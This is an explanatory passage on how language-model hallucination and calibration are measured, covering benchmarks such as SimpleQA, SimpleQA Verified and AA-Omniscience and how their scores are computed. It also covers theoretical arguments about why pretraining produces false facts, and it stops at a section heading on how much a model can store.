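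ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions for 15 models. Some were unanswerable without being there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Others required exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. A guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, despite reasonable accuracy in several cases, because a wrong answer given with near certainty costs almost a full point.

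Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, 0.103 each, and Claude was underconfident in all four categories of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller recent model from Google, had the worst score, 0.367. The only human participant, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person's result is too little to support a general comparison with people.

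Errors in the test itself can make models look overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and its scoring includes calibration error. Most models had a calibration error above 70% when Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a large effort to correct the exam's faulty questions and answers. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the full set and from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions alone. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 40 to 32 on the full set. A confident right answer marked wrong counts as a confident mistake, so part of the apparent overconfidence came from the answer key, and the rest remained after the corrections.

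Models released later in 2026 still differ widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results from a chart-reading quiz with 102 scored answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.8%, but got 84.3% right. Claude Fable 5 matched GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy with a lower average confidence of 89.3%. The quiz tested reading from images, so the results may not apply to closed-book questions about films.

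A small model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities. Google's Gemma 3 4B was right only 16% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for stated confidence. In the worst cases, the model stated high confidence even though its token probabilities were spread out, a sign of real uncertainty.

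### High certainty on questions the model can answer

If a model's probabilities were always spread out when it was wrong, software could flag its errors from those probabilities alone, regardless of tone or stated confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that this check would miss, on questions the model could answer correctly in another setting. They call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

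The researchers first selected trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once at a temperature of zero and five times at 0.5. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, take a test. The text of this second version includes deliberate spelling mistakes and a statement that guessing is better than not answering. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong at a temperature of zero.

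One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. For each measure, the study used the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain.

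Post-training made confident errors more common. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the pretrained Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 made errors with about as much certainty as the 9-billion version, and sometimes slightly more.

Some errors would score above any confidence cut-off by chance, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors after both introductions. For the pretrained Mistral model on trivia, with confidence measured by token probability, the overlap was 28%, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. The overlap was also well above chance for the other models, which suggests that something about particular questions produces these errors.

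The Allspark claim could arise this way. A model might answer "the Matrix" all six times it is asked a plain question, then answer "the Allspark" with 90% confidence when the user first mentions a school project. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, this would be a semantic illusion, because the model answers correctly when the question is worded differently.

The rates are shares of the errors that remained after the researchers selected questions the models could answer and added prompts chosen to cause mistakes, not shares of all the models' answers. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, and the study used only one method for setting the cut-off. It counted a model as knowing an answer if the model answered correctly in the first format, which does not show that the right answer was available to the model in the second.

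The study also excludes questions that a model consistently gets wrong in every format. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines delusions as false answers with abnormally low uncertainty, and finds them in models of different families and sizes. When prompted to reject what they did not know, models were less likely to withdraw delusions than other hallucinations, and this difference remained after training to reject wrong answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be the cause, but does not settle the matter.

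Checks based on uncertainty miss both kinds of error. If nearly every sample names the Allspark, semantic entropy is close to zero, as it would be if nearly every sample named the Matrix. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not claim that their method catches consistent mistakes. Simhi and colleagues tested three ways of withholding uncertain answers, and all three let through a substantial share of the confident errors. A stricter cut-off would stop more of these errors, but it would also withhold more correct answers, many of which had low certainty. In the published version of the study, they report better results on confident errors from a method that examines the model's internal activity.

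## How factual errors are counted

Researchers count factual errors by asking a model questions with known answers and grading each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, such as "I don't know". Published error rates are easy to misread because one may be a share of all questions and another a share of only some of them.

### Writing and checking the questions

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, became a standard test of closed-book answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the test's 4,326 short questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They had people write questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was unsuitable because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so a writer had to ask which city or which company. Each writer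 linked to a page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept it only if the answers matched.

The questions also had to be hard. Writers saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. Many are obscure, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. Fandom.com, which hosts fan wikis, was a source for 410 of the questions.

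To check the finished test, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 and found that the grader had misjudged 15 and the third person had made mistakes in 13. The other 28 pointed to faults in the questions, so the team estimated the test's error rate at about 3%. One faulty question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian fair, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

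### Grading the replies

A language model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and assigns one of the three grades. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grade on two.

The table applies the grading rules from a later version of the test to the question "What object destroys Unicron in the 1986 film?"

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "The Matrix of Leadership" | Correct |
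| "Most people would say the Matrix, but I'd have to check" | Correct |
| "It may be the Allspark, but I'm not certain" | Incorrect |
| "Either the Matrix or the Allspark, I'm not sure which" | Abstained |
| "I don't know" | Abstained |

SimpleQA grades a reply on its final answer, regardless of how sure the reply sounds. It therefore counts some errors that Kim and colleagues would not call hallucinations, such as the hesitant Allspark reply in the third row.

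The usual summary is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and N questions, it simplifies to:

F = 2c / (N + c + i)

In the 2024 results, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 35.0%. But GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions incorrectly and Claude only 36.1%, because Claude left about a third of them unanswered.

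The F-score also favours guessing. If a model attempts one more question with a probability q of being right, the top of the fraction grows by 2q on average and the bottom by 1, so the guess raises the score on average whenever q is more than half of F. At an F-score of 40%, even a guess with a 25% chance of being right raises the expected score.

Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids this problem. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses p points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if q, the probability that the guess is correct, is greater than p / (1 + p). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. None of the models they tested in 2024 would have scored above zero with a penalty of nine.

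### The verified version

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) cuts the SimpleQA test to 1,000 questions. Many of the original questions were near copies of each other, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked the answers against other sources. They also dropped 809 questions because their source sites had adopted controls on how AI companies use their pages.

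Removing faulty questions made the test easier, so the researchers made it harder again by discarding questions that leading models all answered correctly. When several questions shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

The revised grader also accepts numerical answers within a set range. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The original grader rejected a reply of 8,333, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% without any change in the model's knowledge.

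Haas and colleagues looked for other weak points by running the original grader ten times on each reply and reading the replies whose grades varied most. In one case, the question was how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is seven, but the model replied that the series gives no exact number. The grader sometimes counted this as an attempt at an answer and sometimes did not.

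On the verified test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were almost equally accurate when they attempted an answer, at 53.8% and 54.1%. But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Opus 4 attempted 35.5%, so GPT-5 got 43.7% of all the questions wrong, compared with 16.3% for Opus 4. GPT-5 had a much higher F-score, 52.3% against 28.3%, even though it gave more than twice as many false answers.

### AA-Omniscience and its scores

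AA-Omniscience is a newer test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its main score penalizes wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Software based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were too easy or ambiguous. One question is which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case.

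Models have no search tool in this test. They are told to give only the answer, or to say they do not know, because admitting this is better than answering incorrectly. The grader can also mark an answer partially correct if it is nearly complete but has the wrong level of detail. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

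With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, a abstentions and N questions in total, the test produces three scores:

- **Accuracy** = c / N
- **Hallucination rate** = i / (p + i + a)
- **Net score** = 100 × (c − i) / N

The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

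### What a 50% hallucination rate means

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8%. It failed to give a correct answer to 38.4% of the questions, and the hallucination rate applies only to those:

0.384 × 0.498 = 0.191

The model is therefore wrong on 19.1% of all questions. It abstained or gave a partially correct answer on another 19.3%. Its net score is 61.6 − 19.1 = 42.5.

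Of every 1,000 questions, the model gets 616 right and 191 wrong, so about 24% of its 807 answers are false. Its hallucination rate is close to 50% because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the 384 questions it did not get right.

The hallucination rate can rise while the number of false answers falls, because it measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that is right on 60% of questions and wrong on 20% has a rate of 50%. If a later version is right on 80% and wrong on 12%, its rate is 60%.

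Artificial Analysis (2026) published figures for two models that show how the scores interact. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, so it was wrong on 23.8% of all questions. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it was wrong on 22.0%. Both models have a net score of 43.4, because the newer model's extra correct answers were offset by extra wrong ones.

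Even a specialist publication has confused the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gave one model's accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%, but under that definition the right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which means it was wrong on about 40% of all the questions.

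A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis.

### Scores in late 2026

The current version of the test, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns against comparing scores between versions.

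In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

The difference between Claude's accuracy and its net score implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 57% (51% to 63% allowing for rounding), so even the model with the best net score gave a wrong answer more often than not when it did not have the right one. Neither Gemini model was in the top three for net score, and third place was 64. Given their hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy was at most about 66%.

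Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm an error does. A cautious model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 4% would be wrong on only 1.6% of all questions, but its net score of 58.4 would be below Claude's 67. If each wrong answer lost two points instead of one, the cautious model would lead by about 57 to 55. The one-point penalty might be reasonable for a pub quiz, but a question about a drug dose would justify a much higher one.

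The leading Claude entry is also labeled "Default Fallback", which means that another model may answer some of the questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions, so the result reflects both models.

Scores have risen quickly since the test began. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* announcement reported in November 2025 that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 by the time the second version of the test replaced the first.

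### Counting errors in long answers

Answers to short questions are easier to grade than the replies people usually get from chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) acknowledges that accuracy on short questions may not carry over to long replies full of facts. To grade long replies, researchers usually split the text into single claims and check each one.

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method in *FActScore* (2023). They had models write biographies, broke each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and calculated the share of statements that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

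Suppose a chatbot writes: "In the 1986 film, Hot Rod uses the Allspark to destroy Unicron and becomes Rodimus Prime." One way to split this gives three claims:

1. Hot Rod destroys Unicron.
2. He uses the Allspark to do it.
3. He becomes Rodimus Prime.

Two of the three claims are true, so the sentence scores 67%. Adding the film's correct release year as a fourth claim would raise the score to 75% without correcting the error. The score also gives every claim equal weight, although someone who asked for the name of the object would care only about the second claim.

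A model can score well by writing very little. *Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind and others, addressed this with a score that also rewards giving enough supported facts. It introduced a set of prompts called LongFact and a program that splits each reply into claims and checks them with Google Search. Later in 2024, Song, Kim and Iyyer proposed *VeriScore*, which extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice.

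How a study counts claims that the evidence does not settle can greatly change its error rate. In Saeed and Razniewski's check of GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles, leaving out claims that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted gives an error rate of 1.7%, while counting them as false gives nearly 32%.

Some current tests apply a stricter rule to whole documents. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, a panel of three models checks each document against its source files. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule suits legal work, where one invented fact can make a document unusable, but it gives a document with one such error the same score as a document with ten.

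### Counts from real use

Other researchers test chatbots on questions people might ask in everyday life, often with search switched on. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

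The 45% figure includes answers with missing or misleading sources, so it is not a rate of false statements. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The 20% figure is closer to a rate of factual errors, though it counts answers with such a problem rather than individual claims.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found similar results on the website.

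Claude led on AA-Omniscience but not in that test, but the two measure different things. Voting rules vary from place to place and can change between elections, so a model that has learned many facts may still give last year's deadline. Bang and colleagues might not call such an answer a hallucination, but it could still keep someone from voting.

### What the scores leave out

SimpleQA deliberately overrepresents the hardest questions, so a model that gets 40% of them wrong does not necessarily get 40% of its answers wrong in ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a milder form of this limitation. Its closed-book test starts with questions that reflect the interests of many users but keeps only those that are difficult for models. A question about the object in the 1986 Transformers film might be excluded from such a test because most leading models would answer it correctly.

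This selection is useful for comparing models, since questions that every model gets right reveal no differences. But it also means the scores can't measure how often a chatbot is wrong about the things users ask.

Closed-book tests are also a poor guide to how a chatbot performs when it searches the web. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on their test when models can use tools. But search does not prevent errors on every kind of question, as the study of news answers shows. Search is well suited to obscure facts with a stable answer on a web page, but pages about a developing news story may be conflicting or outdated.

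The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which few users tell a chatbot. Kim and colleagues found that a similar instruction sharply reduced confident errors in small models, so a chatbot may guess more often in ordinary conversation than its hallucination rate on the test suggests. The test is also entirely in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries.

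Models might do well because they saw the questions during training. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing results on its public and private questions. Across 86 models, the net scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that leaked questions have not inflated the public scores, although models may still have seen the web pages behind both sets.

Grading mistakes are harder to rule out, because the rules can be inconsistent. Under the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. The instructions also allow 1.75 metres for a man whose listed height is 1.73. SimpleQA Verified uses the same man as an example but allows only 1.72 to 1.74, so 1.75 would be correct on one test and wrong on the other.

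## Why learning from text produces false facts

A model can pick up falsehoods from its training text, but pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first argued this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) gives the current version of the argument, which covers models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The paper also reports an experiment on scoring rules, which concerns why errors survive later training.

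### Error-free text and a calibrated model

The argument assumes that every training example is valid. The distribution that the examples come from, p, therefore gives no probability to E, the set of plausible texts that contain a falsehood. This assumption favours the model, and Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with real training text.

Some models would never state a falsehood, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that recites a random document from its training data. But both predict text badly, which pretraining penalises. A model that matched the text distribution p exactly would also make no errors, but training it would take far more text than anyone could collect.

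The second premise is that the model is calibrated, in a weaker sense than the one used for confidence scores. Calibration here concerns the texts to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. The gap between the total probability that the model gives these texts and the total that p gives them is δ (delta), which is close to zero for a calibrated model. This premise is easy to satisfy, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of exactly zero.

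Pretraining should keep δ small for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for confidence, which is that a mismatch leaves an easy way to lower the training penalty. Here, that means scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by the same factor, and δ is the rate at which the penalty would start to fall. The GPT-4 plots and the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues support the premise only indirectly, because neither measured δ.

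### From writing answers to judging them

The central step turns writing into a yes-or-no question: "Is this text valid?" Imagine a test in which half the examples are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test without further training. It labels a text "valid" if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

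err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text written by the model contains an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- **|V| / |E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** is the calibration gap at the threshold 1/|E|.

The proof covers texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold counts as a mistake on the test, where it has a weight of 1/(2|E|). But the model writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice its weight on the test.

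Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model labels as errors. Doubling their weight on the test gives p's total probability below the threshold, because p only produces valid texts. The model's total probability below the threshold differs from p's by at most δ. Valid texts contribute at most |V| / |E| to the model's total, since there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of that total must be on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

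For one person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong. If a model that has never seen the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The calibration gap is zero, so the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

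If the model instead always gives the same wrong date, its error rate is 100%, but δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero. The theorem explains errors by models that spread probability over many false answers. Kalai and colleagues report what looks like an example in their preprint. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. The theorem does not explain the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, in which a model assigns nearly all its probability to one false answer.

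### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to tell valid spellings from errors because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict another. To study such cases, Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions.

The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, a second person's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once. The paper's informal summary, "if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once", doesn't make clear whether the 20% is a share of examples or of people.

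The singleton rate indicates how much the training data leave out. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper about animal species. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about 20% of future questions will be about birthdays absent from the training data. The predicted errors are on these absent birthdays, not on the singletons, which the model may well have memorised.

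With a probability of at least 99%, any training method satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N accounts for random variation in which examples end up in the training data. The table shows the result for a singleton rate of 20%, before subtracting δ.

| Training examples | Correction for chance | Minimum error rate |
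|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None (the formula gives −71%) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the answers missing from the training data as if they were drawn after training ends, which is valid because training cannot depend on them. However the model labels the dates for an unseen person, it then gets half of that part of the test wrong on average. Doubling that error gives the share of unseen questions, which the singleton rate estimates.

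The supplement also constructs a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the 18% minimum can't be raised much. This model memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it says "I don't know" as often as the source of the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a model that imitates the text learns how often people decline to answer a question, which may not match how often the model lacks the answer.

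### An experimental test

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The model then generated 10,000 new records. Like the Allspark claim, a false record could combine real parts. In the paper's example, Christopher Nolan is listed as the director of *Dune: Part Two*, which Denis Villeneuve directed.

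As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies. Data with fewer one-off facts again led to fewer false statements. The bound also implies that a model can reduce errors by becoming less calibrated, so they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. This cut false statements by about 40% in T5-Small, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so generated uncertain ones less often.

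That figure may not apply to chatbots. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of chatbots, late repetition made the errors more common, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might keep bringing up the repeated facts. The study supports the predicted relationship in small models with artificial data, but it is not fully independent of the theory, because its listed reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala.

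### Errors that rarity does not explain

The singleton bound predicts no minimum error rate for country capitals, because they appear repeatedly in training text and their singleton rate is therefore about zero. As one would expect, models rarely get them wrong.

Rarity doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting non-existent cases that they believed were real, and Kalai and Vempala opened their 2023 paper with such examples. But authors publicise their work, so the title of a book or article usually appears on several web pages. Kalai and colleagues concede that the singleton rate for references should be low, although models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't refute the theorem, which only sets a minimum rate of hallucination.

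One suggested explanation is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The general bound covers such errors, since a poor model also does badly on the "is it valid?" test. An extreme case is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in the training text.

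The argument also applies only to pretrained models. Post-training can teach an assistant to say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which raises δ and weakens the bound. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in their sense. Such an assistant could still state its confidence accurately, because δ measures how closely the model imitates text, not whether it is right 90% of the time when it says it is "90% sure".

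Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent falsehoods. They return to the 2023 version of the theory and consider how much probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If this amount, which they call innovation, is above zero, the model will almost certainly produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone will not prevent this. Conversely, if all the training statements are true, any false statement must be new.

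Their result depends on a strong assumption, which Kalai and Vempala also made, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for sums, or for new sentences that rephrase known facts, because a model can work out that some unseen statements are true.

### The dispute over inevitability

The claim that nobody can eliminate hallucination comes from a different proof. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it fails to match this function on at least one input.

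The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. It lists all the models in a column and all possible questions in a row. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, does the same for the second model and the second question, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A variation makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

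Xu and colleagues prove that no model can be right in every conceivable world. They define the correct answers in their proof based on the models' answers, so the proof does not show that a model must be wrong about film plots in the actual world. They also exempt models that receive outside information, such as search results.

They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which counts "I don't know" as an error unless it is the one correct output. Kalai and colleagues base their reply on abstention. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models.

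In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time and so on, only about one query in a million will be a question after the twentieth. A model could get all of those questions wrong and users would rarely see the errors.

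Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of error as small as desired. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers and returns an empty reply to anything new. This method is impractical for a chatbot because the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. Still, the result weakens the argument that diagonalisation explains everyday errors, which must come from the data or the training method.

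### Breadth and validity

The database system avoids errors by answering very little. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this tension between accuracy and breadth in 2024 using a game about "languages", which they defined as infinite sets of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one. After each, the algorithm must produce an unrevealed string from the same language. They proved that, for any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that identifying the opponent's language is usually impossible.

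Their algorithm gives up breadth to ensure validity, so it may end up producing only a small part of the language. They left open whether an algorithm could have both. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that for most lists of languages, no generator can have both, at least within a large class that includes next-token predictors. They define breadth as the ability to eventually produce every valid string the model has not seen.

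For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all except one, and the algorithm isn't told which. If 57 has not appeared, it may be invalid, or it may just not have come up yet. An algorithm that always names a number larger than any seen so far will make at most one mistake, but it will never return to the smaller numbers it skipped. If it instead treats every unseen number as valid, it will include the invalid one, if there is one.

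Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a learner also receives negative examples, such as "57 is not valid," it can achieve both validity and breadth for every list that can be numbered. They suggest that this is why post-training helps, since ratings identify wrong outputs, whereas ordinary text mostly shows what people do write.

Later results make the trade-off less severe. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei that makes finitely many errors and still covers at least half of the language. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. Panigrahi and colleagues then allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate. This makes some otherwise impossible lists manageable, but for others, even unlimited errors don't increase breadth. All these theorems describe what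 happens after an unlimited number of examples, so we cannot use them to predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong.

### A widely described film

Rarity alone does not explain the Allspark claim, because many plot summaries, reviews and fan pages describe the 1986 film. If all of them named the Matrix as the object that destroys Unicron, a good enough model would give "Allspark" almost no probability. A model that gives it 15%, as in the invented example, has either learned from false text or represents the film poorly, perhaps through a mistaken association with the 2007 film.

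## Broad but imprecise knowledge

A language model can learn the outline of a film from its training text and still lose the details that distinguish that film from a later one in the same series. Limited storage is one cause. A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored, or give a more common answer instead.

### How parameters hold facts

Most of a model's parameters are weights, numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, summarises research showing that one part of each layer, the feed-forward network, works like a memory of keys and values. In simplified form:

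output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming list, kᵢ is a pattern held in the weights (the key), and vᵢ is the list of numbers that goes with it (the value). The function f sets how much of each value the layer adds, with more added when x resembles the matching key. Adding a value raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. A passage about Unicron might match keys whose values raise the score of "Matrix".

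A key can match partially. "The 1986 Transformers film" and "the 2007 Transformers film" share most of their words, so they probably match many of the same keys, whereas a database would keep the two films in separate rows. Researchers have traced some facts to particular neurons and edited them there, but the model also uses the same weights for other facts.

### How much a model can store

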